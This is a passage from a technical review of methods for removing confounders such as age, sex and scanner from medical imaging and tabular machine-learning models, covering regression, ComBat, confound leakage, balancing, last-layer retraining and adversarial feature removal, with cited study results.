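Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, measured this loss in five tabular data sets, on subjects such as income and credit, and in two chest X-ray tasks. In one experiment, they removed half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer of them, then trained models to learn features independent of group membership. In the tabular data, AUCs fell by 0.07 to 0.19. The gap in error rates between groups widened in four of the five data sets, and in one Dutch data set it rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

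The results for chest X-rays were milder. AUCs fell by only about 0.01, and the gap in error rates narrowed from about 0.1 to 0.05. But a probe could still recover the patient's sex from the features with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98, so some information about sex remained. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies reported benefits from such methods because they, too, failed to remove all the demographic information.

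They prefer a weaker requirement, that the features be independent of the group among people with the same outcome. This allows average scores to differ when the disease is more common in one group. AUCs stayed within 0.03 of those of the uncorrected models, and the gap in error rates shrank in four of the five tabular data sets. However, this requirement can hide real differences in disease severity between groups.

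Meeting this requirement also does not guarantee an unbiased estimate of the input's effect. In the worked example with noise of variance 1, the biased score 1.5X meets the requirement and also passes the partial confounder test.

### Variables that should not be adjusted for

A variable that is a consequence of the outcome can look like a confounder because it correlates with both the scan and the disease. Suppose that in the worked example, W is the number of times a person visits a memory clinic, on a suitable scale, and W = Y + new noise. Let both noise terms have variance 1. A model with X and Z has the correct slope of 1 for X. Adding W changes the best prediction to:

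E[Y | X, Z, W] = (X + Z + W)/2

The slope of X has fallen to 0.5, because W already contains much of what the scan shows about the disease. The average squared error has also fallen, from 1 to 0.5, so a researcher who chose control variables by predictive accuracy would keep W. But W would be little help in predicting disease in someone who has not yet seen a doctor. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) discusses this kind of problem, in which adding a variable makes a regression coefficient differ from the effect it is meant to represent.

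Adjusting for a collider can create a large false link between two variables. Suppose X and Y are independent and C = X + Y + noise, where X, Y and the noise each have variance 1. Regressing Y on X gives a slope of zero. Adding C to the model changes the slope of X to −0.5, because among people with the same C, those with a higher X tend to have a lower Y. *The Sources of Statistical Bias Series* (2021) demonstrates the problem with simulated data in which X explained almost none of the variation in Y. Adding the collider raised the share explained to 79%, which could look like an improvement. Adjusting for a consequence of the collider can also cause bias.

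According to *Paradoxical Collider Effect in the Analysis of Non-Communicable Disease Epidemiological Data* (2018), conditioning on a collider can make predictions more accurate, although researchers should usually avoid it when estimating causal effects.

For causal questions, *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends adjusting only for variables that precede the treatment and directly or indirectly cause the treatment, the outcome or both. To estimate only the treatment's direct effect, it recommends also adjusting for variables on the path from treatment to outcome.

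Unlike age, some variables that researchers often treat as confounders can result from the disease. Illness can cause head motion or lead to the use of a portable X-ray machine, so adjusting for these variables may remove signs of the disease itself. If the variable is a treatment that began after diagnosis, such as a chest tube, it is safer to train the network on images taken before the treatment.

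## What happens when the data are corrected before training?

A researcher can correct for a confounder such as age or scanner by changing the data before training an ordinary network on them. Regressing the confounder out changes the features, while balancing keeps them the same and changes which examples the network learns from or how much each one counts.

### How to regress a confounder out

The standard procedure corrects each feature separately:

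1. In the training data, fit a line that predicts the feature from the confounder: X<sub>j</sub> = a<sub>j</sub> + b<sub>j</sub>Z + remainder, where X<sub>j</sub> is feature number j.
2. Subtract a<sub>j</sub> + b<sub>j</sub>Z from the feature's value in every training example, which leaves the remainder.
3. Correct the test examples in the same way, with the a<sub>j</sub> and b<sub>j</sub> from the training data.
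4. Train the model on the remainders.

Suppose the hippocampus in the training data has an average volume of 3.5 cm³ at age 70 and shrinks by 0.02 cm³ a year. The expected volume at 80 is 3.3 cm³, so an 80-year-old with a volume of 3.1 cm³ gets a corrected value of −0.2 cm³. Anyone who uses the model later needs each new patient's age to make the same correction. If the confounder is a category, such as the hospital, the procedure subtracts that hospital's average, so it cannot correct measurements from a hospital that was not in the training data.

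Some researchers have fitted the line to the whole dataset before splitting the data into training and test sets. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) tested this in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, where they predicted sex from brain scans of 122 women and 95 men. Men's brains are larger on average, so they treated brain size as the confounder to find out whether the sexes also differ in local structure. After the correction, predictions from white matter were significantly worse than guessing, and so were some predictions from grey matter.

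This happens because sex and brain size are strongly related. Regressing brain size out of the whole dataset removes most of each feature's correlation with sex, leaving less than random data would show. If a feature still happens to correlate positively with sex in the training set, it must correlate negatively in the test set for the two to cancel out. A model that learns the positive relationship is then wrong on the test set more often than right. In Snoek and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 random features and a confounder identical to the outcome, the models got every test case wrong. When the researchers estimated the correction from the training data alone, the simulated models performed at chance, as they should, and the predictions from real scans were better than chance again.

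In *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, More, Eickhoff and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern when they predicted sex from the resting brain activity of 377 people. Correcting the whole dataset brought accuracy close to chance. Fitting the correction to the training data alone gave an estimate closer to the model's performance on 54 other people. They also corrected the training data together with scans of 484 people from a different study, who varied much more in age. The corrected features still correlated with brain size in both groups, probably because a single line fitted to two different groups is too steep for one and too shallow for the other.

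Estimating the correction from the training data is therefore the better practice, but the coefficients may not fit new people. In the UK Biobank data described earlier, such a correction made predictions of age worse than chance.

### The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem

In linear regression, a feature's coefficient is the same whether the researcher regresses the confounder out of the features first or includes it in the model. Econometricians call this the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem. To see why it holds, suppose that a regression of the outcome on one feature and the confounder gives the following result, leaving out the constant:

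Y = bX + cZ + e

Here e is the error, which least squares makes uncorrelated with both X and Z in the data. Now regress X on Z, which gives X = dZ + R, where R is the remainder. Substituting this into the equation gives:

Y = bR + (bd + c)Z + e

R is uncorrelated with Z because it is the residual from the regression on Z. It is also uncorrelated with e because it is a combination of X and Z. Regressing Y on R alone therefore gives the same coefficient b as the full regression. This also holds for many features if the researcher regresses the confounder out of all of them.

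In the earlier worked example, X = Z + U and Y = X + Z + noise, so R is U. Both methods give a slope of 1, but their predictions differ. The corrected model predicts U, and the model that includes the confounder predicts X + Z. If the noise has variance 1, their average squared errors are 5 and 1, respectively. Snoek and colleagues make the related point that including the confounder in the model adjusts the coefficients for it but not the model's accuracy, which then includes whatever the confounder contributes.

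The theorem applies to ordinary least squares. Even adding a penalty on the size of the coefficients, as researchers often do when they have many features, breaks the exact equality. With non-linear models, the two methods can differ greatly. Suppose an old scanner produces images that are noisier than those from a new one but equally bright on average. Regressing out the scanner subtracts the same average from both sets of images, so the difference in noise remains. A linear model cannot use that difference, but a neural network can use it to recognise the scanner. The disagreement over whether to correct the data or the model is therefore mostly about models such as neural networks.

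### ComBat and batch effects

Laboratories that measure the activity of thousands of genes process their samples in batches, and each batch shifts the measurements slightly. Researchers developed ComBat to remove these shifts and later adopted it for brain scans, treating each site or scanner as a batch. This popular method did better overall than five others in a 2011 comparison, *Removing Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data*.

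ComBat assumes that each site can both shift a feature and stretch its spread. It corrects each value as follows:

corrected value = (X − α − βC − γ)/δ + α + βC

- α is the feature's overall average.
- C is a characteristic whose effect the researcher wants to keep, such as age, and β is the size of that effect.
- γ is the site's shift.
- δ is the factor by which the site stretches the spread.

A small site gives unreliable estimates of γ and δ for any single feature, so ComBat stabilizes them using information from the site's other features.

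When patients are more common at some sites than at others, part of the difference between sites is a real effect of the disease, and ComBat removes it unless the researcher includes the diagnosis in C. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, showed that if the diagnosis is included, the estimated difference between groups is correct, but later analyses overestimate how certain it is.

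For example, suppose one batch contains 50 samples from group A and 10 from group B, and another contains 10 from A and 50 from B. Only comparisons within a batch can separate the effect of the group from that of the batch. By Nygaard and colleagues' formula, these 120 samples are only as informative as about 67 spread evenly over the batches. An analyst who treats the corrected data as free of batch effects will calculate the uncertainty as if all 120 were evenly spread. A test meant to have a 5% false positive rate will then have a rate of about 14%. Collecting more samples does not lower this rate if the groups remain as unevenly spread.

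The error arises because ComBat corrects the measurements for batch but not the group labels. By the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, a correct analysis would regress the batch out of both, which would show how little the group labels vary within each batch.

Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that compared the multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone with a generic version. Several batches contained only one of the two drugs. After correction with ComBat, 2,011 genes appeared to respond differently to the drugs, compared with only 11 when the researchers used uncorrected data and included the batch in the statistical model. The original study had prepared its data differently, so these figures do not show how many of its published findings were false. But the ComBat procedure also produced apparent group differences in random numbers. In another experiment, where the groups were spread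 more evenly across batches, including the batch in the model instead of using ComBat reduced the count from 1,003 to 377.

They recommend spreading the groups evenly over the batches from the start or, failing that, including the batch in the model. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* calls the second option a one-step method because it corrects and analyses the data together.

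#### ComBat in machine learning

The problem is worse in prediction. If ComBat needs the diagnosis to preserve the effects of disease, it also needs the diagnosis of every test patient, which is what the model is supposed to predict. Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, measured the consequences in four tasks, using data selected so that site and outcome were strongly related. To predict age, for example, they took people aged 19 to 26 from one study, 27 to 40 from another, 41 to 60 from a third and 61 to 79 from a fourth.

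| Task | No correction | ComBat without the outcome | ComBat with the true outcome | Nieto and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from brain scans (average error in years) | 6.20 | 15.93 | 4.28 | 4.12 |
| Sex from brain scans (AUC) | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Dementia or mild cognitive impairment from brain scans (AUC) | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Death in hospital among patients with sepsis, from blood tests (AUC) | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

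Without the outcome as a covariate, ComBat removed so much information about age that the age model predicted roughly the average age for everyone. Including the true outcome gave good scores, but no clinic could achieve them, because it would need to know each patient's outcome before predicting it.

Nieto and colleagues' own method, PrettYharmonize, corrects each test case once for every possible outcome, as if that outcome were the true one. One model makes a prediction from each version, and another combines the predictions. On simulated data in which only the site predicted the outcome, the method was right 52% to 59% of the time, compared with 75% to 83% for an uncorrected model and 50% for guessing. It therefore removed most of the site's influence, but not all. Site and outcome were related in the same way in the training and test data, so some of the method's advantage in the table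 could still come from information about the site.

When the researchers selected data in which site and outcome were unrelated, ComBat did no harm but did not meaningfully improve on pooling the uncorrected data. It might be more useful for a model that has to work at a new site, but the researchers did not test this.

Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring the scanner's effect separately. If the same volunteers travel to every site, or every site scans the same test object, differences between the scans cannot come from the disease. These measurements cost more, and researchers have to repeat them when a site changes its equipment.

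### Confound leakage

Regressing out a confounder can also put information about it into the features. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Confound-leakage* by using the outcome itself as the confounder. No confounder can be more strongly related to the outcome, so a successful correction should leave the model with little or nothing to predict from.

They began with a bank's records of whether customers had signed up for a savings product, and trained a small decision tree, which classifies each case by applying a few yes-or-no tests to its features. When they regressed the outcome out of the features, the tree's AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98, although it should have fallen. This happened even though the corrected features were almost identical to the originals, with a median correlation of 0.99.

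Removing a confounder can improve predictions by exposing real signal that it had hidden. To test whether this explained the rise, the researchers shuffled each feature among the customers, which destroyed any real relationship with the outcome. The tree's AUC on the shuffled features was 0.48, about the same as guessing. After they regressed the outcome out of the shuffled features, it was 0.99. The shuffled features contained no real signal, so the correction must have added the information.

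The information gets into a test case's features because correcting them requires the case's confounder value. In this experiment, the researchers corrected each test customer's features using that customer's true outcome.

They repeated the test on ten public datasets. Regressing out the outcome improved predictions in eight of them with decision trees, in seven with random forests (which combine many trees), and in five with a support vector machine that allows curved boundaries. It also improved predictions in seven with a neural network, though the network had only one hidden layer. Linear models did worse after the correction, as expected.

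Weaker confounders can leak too. The researchers simulated confounders whose correlation with the outcome ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. They found signs of leakage with random forests in five of the ten datasets, and stronger confounders leaked more.

#### Two ways in which information leaks

Leakage can occur when a feature takes only a few distinct values. Suppose that a feature is either 0 or 1, and that it equals 1 for 50 of 100 healthy people and 51 of 100 patients. Regressing out the diagnosis subtracts 0.50 from every healthy person's value and 0.51 from every patient's:

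| | Feature was 0 | Feature was 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Patients | −0.51 | 0.49 |

The original feature contained almost no information about who was ill, but the corrected one identifies every patient, because no healthy person has the value −0.51 or 0.49. A linear model can hardly use such tiny differences, but a decision tree can separate the four values with a few splits.

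Hamdan and colleagues found this in data on heart disease. A tree given two yes-or-no features had 117 nodes and an AUC of 0.74. After the correction, a tree with five nodes had an AUC of 0.99. Rounding a feature is enough to cause the problem. When they tried to predict random numbers from an unrelated feature, the correction did not help, but when they first rounded the feature to one digit, the corrected feature explained about 70% of the variation. Many ordinary variables, such as ages in years and questionnaire scores, are also rounded.

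Leakage can also occur when a feature does not follow a bell curve. Suppose that half of the healthy people have values near 0, while the other half and all the patients have values near 4. Subtracting each group's average, which is 2 for healthy people and 4 for patients, moves the healthy people to −2 and 2 and the patients to 0. Someone with a value of 4 before the correction could have been healthy or ill, but afterwards the groups no longer overlap. The researchers saw a similar shift in real data on house prices.

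Many slightly skewed features can together have the same effect. In a simulation with 100 skewed features unrelated to the outcome, a random forest explained 23% of the variation in the outcome after the correction, but none when the 100 features were normally distributed.

#### Diagnosing ADHD from speech

Using the outcome as a confounder is an artificial test, but Hamdan and colleagues also found leakage in a realistic project. They used 6,016 speech measurements from each of 126 people, some of whom had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A random forest recognised ADHD with an AUC of 0.71. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score raised the AUC to 0.86, which would have made the model look like a much better diagnostic tool.

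Depression accounted for most of the rise. Its correlation with ADHD in the sample was 0.61. Regressing out only the depression score raised the AUC to 0.91, and the AUC was still 0.84 when the researchers shuffled the speech measurements before the regression. The new model was therefore largely detecting depression, which the researchers had tried to remove, and could have led doctors to diagnose depressed people with ADHD. None of the ten measurements it relied on most were among the original model's top ten.

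Estimating the correction only from healthy people, which researchers do to avoid removing the effects of disease, did not prevent the leak. The AUC still rose to 0.83, and to 0.79 with shuffled measurements.

#### What to do about leakage

Hamdan and colleagues advise researchers to take the following steps when they combine regressing out with a non-linear model:

1. Measure how strongly each confounder is related to the outcome and the features, because a confounder strongly related to the outcome is the most dangerous.
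2. Compare the model's performance with and without the correction, and investigate any improvement.
3. Shuffle the features, apply the correction and train the model again. If it still does better than chance, information has probably leaked.
4. If leakage seems likely, consider another method, such as balancing the sample or removing the confounder inside the network.

A correction can pass the shuffling test and still leak information. In one of their simulations, a correction clearly leaked information, but shuffling the features did not reveal it, because the leak depended on how the feature was distributed at each value of the confounder and shuffling destroyed this too. Shuffling separately within each value of the confounder did reveal the leak, but this is harder to do with several confounders or a continuous one. A lack of improvement after correction does not rule out leakage either,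 since a correction can remove real signal and leak the confounder at the same time.

### Why pixels are awkward to correct

The volume of the hippocampus measures the same thing in every scan, but the same pixel can show a rib in one chest X-ray and lung in another, depending on the patient's size and posture. Regressing age out of every pixel subtracts a faint, average pattern of ageing from each image, regardless of where that patient's own signs of age appear.

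Brain researchers reduce this problem by using software to fit every scan to a standard brain. Snoek and colleagues corrected 412,473 points of grey matter in this way. However, *Hierarchical modelling of functional brain networks in population and individuals* (Farahibozorg, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2021) points out that even after fitting, the regions responsible for particular functions lie in different places in different people. This can result from errors in the fitting, differences in anatomy, or real differences in where a function is located.

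Information about the confounder may also lie in a combination of pixels. Suppose that, at each of two hospitals, two neighbouring pixels are each black half the time and white half the time. At one hospital the two pixels always match, and at the other they always differ. Each pixel has the same average at both hospitals, so regressing out the hospital from each pixel changes nothing. A network can still identify the hospital every time by comparing the two pixels. Differences in sharpness and texture between scanners work in much the same way.

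More and colleagues checked for such combinations by trying to predict brain size from all the corrected features together, and found that they could not do so in the training data. But they used a linear model, which guarantees this result, because if each feature is uncorrelated with brain size, so is any weighted sum of the features. The check therefore could not have detected a combination like that of the two pixels. More and colleagues knew of no method that directly removes combined effects from the input.

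Regressing out the department would not fix the inverted X-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department. It would subtract the average emergency image from every emergency X-ray and the average ward image from every ward X-ray. An unusually dense area would still be darker than average in one department and brighter than average in the other, so a network could still tell the departments apart. Inverting the emergency X-rays back would solve the problem completely, but someone would first have to notice the inversion.

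Images also have the properties that make leakage more likely. Most image formats store brightness in whole numbers, dark backgrounds skew the values, and a single image has many thousands of pixels. Hamdan and colleagues tested tables of measurements, not images, so how much pixels leak in practice is still unknown.

### Balancing the sample

After balancing, knowing the confounder no longer helps to predict the outcome in the training data. Of the five samples described earlier, the one with equal pneumonia rates at both hospitals gave the best results in Indiana.

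Researchers can balance a sample in several ways. Matching pairs each patient with a control of the same age, sex or hospital and leaves out everyone without a partner. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, describe three alternatives, which they apply to classes of unequal size but which work in the same way for combinations of outcome and confounder:

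- Subsetting discards examples at random from the larger groups until all groups are as small as the smallest.
- Upsampling keeps every example but shows the network those from small groups more often.
- Upweighting multiplies the errors on examples from small groups, so that each group counts equally. On average, this has the same effect as upsampling.

Suppose a study has 80 old patients, 20 young patients, 20 old controls and 80 young controls. Subsetting leaves 20 people in each group, or 80 of the original 200. Upweighting keeps all 200 and counts each young patient and old control four times. By a common formula for weighted samples, this is about as informative as 128 people with equal weights, so upweighting wastes less data than subsetting. However, the network trains repeatedly on the same 40 people and may memorise them. Weighting cannot help if a group is empty, as in the Covid-19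 collection whose healthy X-rays all came from children.

A network trained on balanced data can still use the confounder. If patients and controls have the same ages, age alone no longer predicts the disease, but the network may still estimate age from the scan and use it to detect whether the brain has shrunk more than is normal for that age. Researchers usually want this. However, balancing removes the information that older people are more likely to be ill, along with any other signal that the disease shares with age.

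#### Many confounders and continuous ones

Each additional confounder divides the sample further. Five confounders with two values each produce 32 combinations, or 64 groups when each combination is split into patients and controls. Many of these groups will be empty or nearly empty even in a large study. A continuous confounder such as age has to be divided into bands, and patients may still be older than controls within a band. Narrower bands reduce this difference but contain fewer people.

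Matching the average age of patients and controls is also not enough. If all the patients are 50, and half the controls are 30 and the other half 70, the averages are equal, but a network that can estimate age can still separate the groups perfectly.

Matching on a variable closely tied to the outcome leaves an unusual sample. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of predicting grip strength from brain scans without relying on sex. Matching men and women on strength would discard many of the strongest and weakest people, so the study would be less sensitive and the model would never learn from people at either end of the range. Similarly, More and colleagues warn that matching the sexes on brain size selects men with small brains and women with large ones, who do not represent the population.

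#### When balancing raises the score

Snoek and colleagues also tried discarding people until brain size was nearly unrelated to sex. This left 117 of their 217 participants for the analysis of grey matter and 131 for white matter. Accuracy rose in many of the analyses, although the researchers had expected it to fall because the model had less data and could no longer rely on brain size.

Snoek and colleagues found that the people they had discarded to balance the data were harder to classify than those they kept. To illustrate this, they ran 1,000 simulations and examined the one in which balancing raised accuracy the most, from 59% to 80%. A model trained on the remaining cases misclassified 20% of them and 75% of the discarded ones. They conclude that discarding cases inflates accuracy and is not an appropriate way to control for a confounder.

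This conclusion may be too strong. Suppose being male raises the value of a feature and having a large brain lowers it. Men with large brains then resemble women on this feature. Balancing discards many of these men, and accuracy rises because the confounder no longer hides a real difference between the sexes. The discarded cases would be harder to classify here too. The researchers think such masking is unlikely in their scans because brain size is so strongly related to sex. In either case, a score on a balanced subset applies only to people like those in the subset and can overstate how well the model would do with everyone else.

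Matching before collecting the data avoids discarding anyone afterwards, but the researcher must know about the confounder in advance. Brain size, for instance, is unknown until after the scan.

### Deep feature reweighting

Deep feature reweighting applies balancing only to the last layer of a network:

1. Train the whole network on the original, unbalanced data.
2. Freeze the backbone, so that the learned features no longer change.
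3. Take data that the network has not seen and select equal numbers from every combination of outcome and confounder.
4. Discard the last layer and train a new one on this balanced set.

The method assumes that the backbone has learned both the intended and the spurious features, but the last layer relies too much on the spurious ones. If so, training a new last layer can correct the problem. That layer has far fewer parameters than the whole network, so a small balanced set may be enough to train it, and researchers need to record the confounder only for that set.

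Hill and colleagues studied why retraining the last layer works. They used four standard benchmarks, including the celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare and bird photographs in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. They judged each network by its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately, such as blond men.

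Earlier studies had reported improvements even when the retraining data were as unbalanced as the original data. Hill and colleagues first suspected that this was related to how networks compress their training examples, but their experiments did not support the idea. They found that retraining helped mainly because the new data were better balanced, and that it brought no improvement when the balance was unchanged.

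Some of the earlier methods balanced the groups indirectly. One made the outcomes equally common, which increased the share of blond men because blond hair is the rarer outcome. Another, automatic feature reweighting, gives more weight to examples that the original network gets wrong. Apart from an adjustment for class size, the weight is proportional to e<sup>−γp</sup>, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct answer and γ is a setting the researcher chooses. If γ is 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Examples that break a spurious pattern tend to have a low p, so this weighting increases their influence even if nobody has recorded the confounder. It also increases the influence of mislabeled examples.

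*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) finds that deep feature reweighting is limited because a single learned feature often contains both intended and spurious information, which the new last layer can only keep or discard together. The paper proposes also retraining the earlier step that summarises the different parts of the image, because the two kinds of information are often still in separate places at that point.

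The balanced set can also be too small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that very few usable examples may remain when data are scarce and the spurious correlation is strong. For example, if only 1% of 500 held-out scans come from young patients, a balanced set with two age groups has five scans in each of its four groups. Pfeuffer and colleagues add that the method becomes infeasible with many confounders, and that continuous confounders are hard to balance without dividing them into bands.

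A new last layer also cannot recover a feature that the backbone never learned. In the experiment with joined digits and photographs, the networks had learned nothing usable from the cars and trucks, so reweighting the learned features would not have helped. Balancing the data before training the backbone might have helped, because the digit would no longer have predicted the answer.

### The case for correcting first

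The best argument for correcting the data is that other people can see what the researcher did. For example, a neurologist can compare a correction of 0.02 cm³ a year for the hippocampus with what is known about ageing. A matched sample is even easier to explain. If patients and controls have the same distribution of ages, no network, however complicated, can separate them by age alone.

Corrected data also work with any model, including commercial software that the researcher cannot modify. One team can correct the data and several others can analyse them. Nygaard and colleagues acknowledge this convenience but warn that the results can be unreliable when the study groups are unevenly spread across the batches.

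Researchers can test the correction before they train the final model. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* compares three ways to control for sex and recruitment site: regressing them out, discarding examples and repeating examples. For each method, the researchers tested whether sex and site still predicted alcohol misuse, and whether the scans still predicted sex and site. Researchers can reject a correction that fails such a test before anyone sees a high accuracy score.

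These advantages are greater for balancing than for regressing out. Anyone can count people to confirm that a sample is balanced. Zero correlations between corrected features and the confounder are less conclusive. The corrected yes-or-no feature in the example above has a correlation of exactly zero with the diagnosis and still identifies every patient. A researcher who plans to train a neural network on corrected features therefore needs to test them with a model at least as flexible as the network.

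## Can the confounder be removed from the features a network learns?

Features in a network's later layers tend to respond to the same kind of thing wherever it appears in an image, so they are easier to correct than raw pixels. Researchers can remove a confounder from these features during training, so that the backbone adapts to the correction, or edit the features after the backbone is trained.

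### Adversarial training

Zhao and colleagues designed CF-Net (confounder-free neural network) to stop their HIV network from relying on age. It has three parts:

- The feature extractor is the backbone, which turns a scan into 4,096 features.
- The predictor estimates the diagnosis from these features.
- The confounder predictor, a small network with two layers, estimates age from the same features.

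Each round of training has three steps:

1. Adjust the feature extractor and the predictor to improve the diagnosis.
2. Keep the feature extractor fixed and adjust the confounder predictor to estimate age better.
3. Keep the confounder predictor fixed and adjust the feature extractor to make the age estimates worse.

Researchers call this adversarial training because the last two steps have opposite goals. The feature extractor and the predictor minimise the following quantity, while the confounder predictor maximises its last term:

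L<sub>p</sub> + λ · corr²(Z, Ẑ)

- L<sub>p</sub> is the error in predicting the diagnosis.
- corr²(Z, Ẑ) is the squared correlation between true age and estimated age.
- λ sets how much the correlation counts. Zhao and colleagues used 1.

The squared correlation works for continuous confounders such as age, and training can't lower it by reversing the age estimates. If training only had to increase the estimates' error, it could make them high for young people and low for old people, but the features would still reveal age.

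#### Why the confounder predictor learns from one outcome group

In the HIV study, the second and third steps used only healthy controls. The patients were older on average, so a feature that detects HIV also correlates with age across the whole sample. Any method that fully removes that correlation would also remove some of the signs of HIV. Controls all have the same diagnosis, so a feature that predicts age among them must reflect normal ageing. Zhao and colleagues left the patients out of these steps because HIV speeds up brain ageing, which would mix the effects of age and disease.

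The goal is therefore to make the features independent of age among people with the same diagnosis, not in the sample as a whole. Training on controls enforces this only for controls, so the features could still depend on age among patients.

CF-Net improved balanced accuracy most where the uncorrected network had done worst:

| Test group | Uncorrected network | CF-Net |
|---|---|---|
| All 345 participants | 71.6% | 74.1% |
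| Age-matched subset | 68.4% | 74.2% |
| Younger people in that subset | 59.7% | 69.0% |
| Older people in that subset | 75.3% | 82.4% |

The improvement was statistically significant in the matched subset (p = 0.035) and among its younger members (p = 0.045), but not in the other two rows. CF-Net recognised 63% of the younger patients, compared with 36% for the uncorrected network. Its heat maps put less weight on regions near the ventricles and the cerebellum, which change with age, and more on regions that other studies have linked to HIV.

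#### The choice of group

Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to distinguish boys from girls using brain scans of 674 people aged 12 to 21. The confounder was puberty, which was more advanced in the girls. Either sex could serve as the group for training the confounder predictor, so the researchers tried boys alone, girls alone, and everyone together.

| Network | All participants | Subset matched on puberty | Participants at an earlier stage of puberty |
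|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 90.3% | 87.3% | 79.5% |
| CF-Net, confounder predictor trained on everyone | 83.0% | 83.3% | 74.1% |
| CF-Net, trained on girls | 85.2% | 84.3% | 78.2% |
| CF-Net, trained on boys | 88.8% | 88.5% | 87.8% |

The uncorrected network had the highest score on the full sample, where puberty helps predict sex. On the matched subset, the version trained on boys did slightly better. The difference was significant only among participants at an earlier stage of puberty, and the uncorrected network often misclassified girls in this group as boys.

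Training on girls was worse than no correction, even on the matched subset. Zhao and colleagues explain that the boys covered the full range of puberty scores, while few girls had low scores. A researcher who chose the wrong group could therefore make the network worse, and might not notice without a matched test set.

If the outcome is continuous, there is no single group in which it stays the same. The researchers predicted bone age from 12,611 X-rays of children's hands and treated sex as the confounder, because the boys were 16 months older on average. They trained the confounder predictor only on children between 75 and 175 months old, resampled so that boys and girls had the same distribution of ages. The average error fell from 13.8 to 11.2 months. Without this restriction, CF-Net was about as accurate as the uncorrected network.

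CF-Net can use unmatched participants, which matching would discard, but it still needs some overlap between patients and controls in the confounder. Zhao and colleagues say that if every patient is older than every control, no method can guarantee that it will remove the bias using the data alone.

### What adversaries leave behind

The features may still contain the confounder even when the confounder predictor fails. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks to classify the sentiment of tweets or to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user. At the same time, they trained an adversary to predict the race, gender or age of the tweet's author from the features. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the adversary's final accuracy was about 50%.

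They then froze the features and trained a new classifier on them. It had the same design as the adversary and used the same tweets, but was right more often than chance:

| Task and attribute | New classifier's accuracy without adversarial training | New classifier's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
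| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed about half of the above-chance accuracy for race, but only about a fifth for gender and age. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the new classifier recognised race in the sentiment task with 59.7% accuracy instead of 56.0%.

A likely reason is that the backbone adapts to one adversary that is still changing, whereas the new classifier learns from fixed features. Rare words also seem to contribute. The tweets whose authors' race the new classifiers consistently recognised contained rarer words, which the network had seen too few times to neutralise.

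Elazar and Goldberg tried using larger adversaries, giving adversaries more weight in training, and using several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the leak of race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn to judge sentiment. No setting worked best for every task, and none removed the attributes completely. Elazar and Goldberg advise researchers never to trust the adversary's own score and to test the features with a newly trained classifier.

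Zhao and colleagues did run such a test by training a confounder predictor from scratch on CF-Net's features. Its age estimates correlated with true age at only 0.12, compared with 0.95 for the uncorrected network. This is strong evidence that CF-Net removed most of the information about age, but the study had only 223 controls, too few to rule out a weak remaining relationship.

#### Several confounders at once

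Adversarial training becomes harder with more confounders. *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models* (Vento, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 1,262 brain scans from three studies, with age, sex and site as confounders. The network had to sort people into four groups: healthy, HIV, mild cognitive impairment, and HIV with cognitive impairment.

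The adversary reduced the link between predictions and site, and usually the link with sex, but the correlation with age stayed between 0.38 and 0.54. Average accuracy across the four groups was 26% to 28%, barely better than guessing, compared with 44% to 50% for the uncorrected network. Vento and colleagues blame the need for a separate adversarial component for each confounder. The data may also have contributed, because one study included no one with HIV. An adversary trained on all four groups together would therefore remove signs of disease along with signs of the site.

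Leming, Das and Im (2023), in *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI*, used a network called MUCRAN to remove 11 confounders at once, including age, sex, marital status and several scanner settings. They trained it on 17,076 routine hospital scans to recognise Alzheimer's disease. They trained its backbone as if every patient had the same value of each confounder, so that its features would stop distinguishing patients by those values. MUCRAN's predictions of the confounders had AUCs within about 0.1 of chance, but Elazar and Goldberg warn against this kind of evidence, which relies on a network's own failure to predict a confounder.

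MUCRAN correctly diagnosed 84.6% of recent age-matched scans from its home hospital, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary network. These figures exclude scans on which ten copies of the network did not clearly agree, and MUCRAN's figure excludes more scans. Both networks were right on 57.9% of all 3,948 age-matched scans from every test hospital. Removing the confounders may have made agreement between the copies a better guide to which scans the network could classify, but it did not make the network more accurate overall.

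### Normalisation layers

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Metadata Normalization*, put the regression itself inside the network, without an adversary. Metadata are recorded facts about each example, such as age or scanner. Networks process training examples in batches, and for each batch the new layer does the following:

1. Fit a linear model of each feature: F = β<sub>Z</sub>Z + β<sub>Y</sub>Y + remainder, where Z is the confounder and Y is the outcome.
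2. Subtract only β<sub>Z</sub>Z from the feature.
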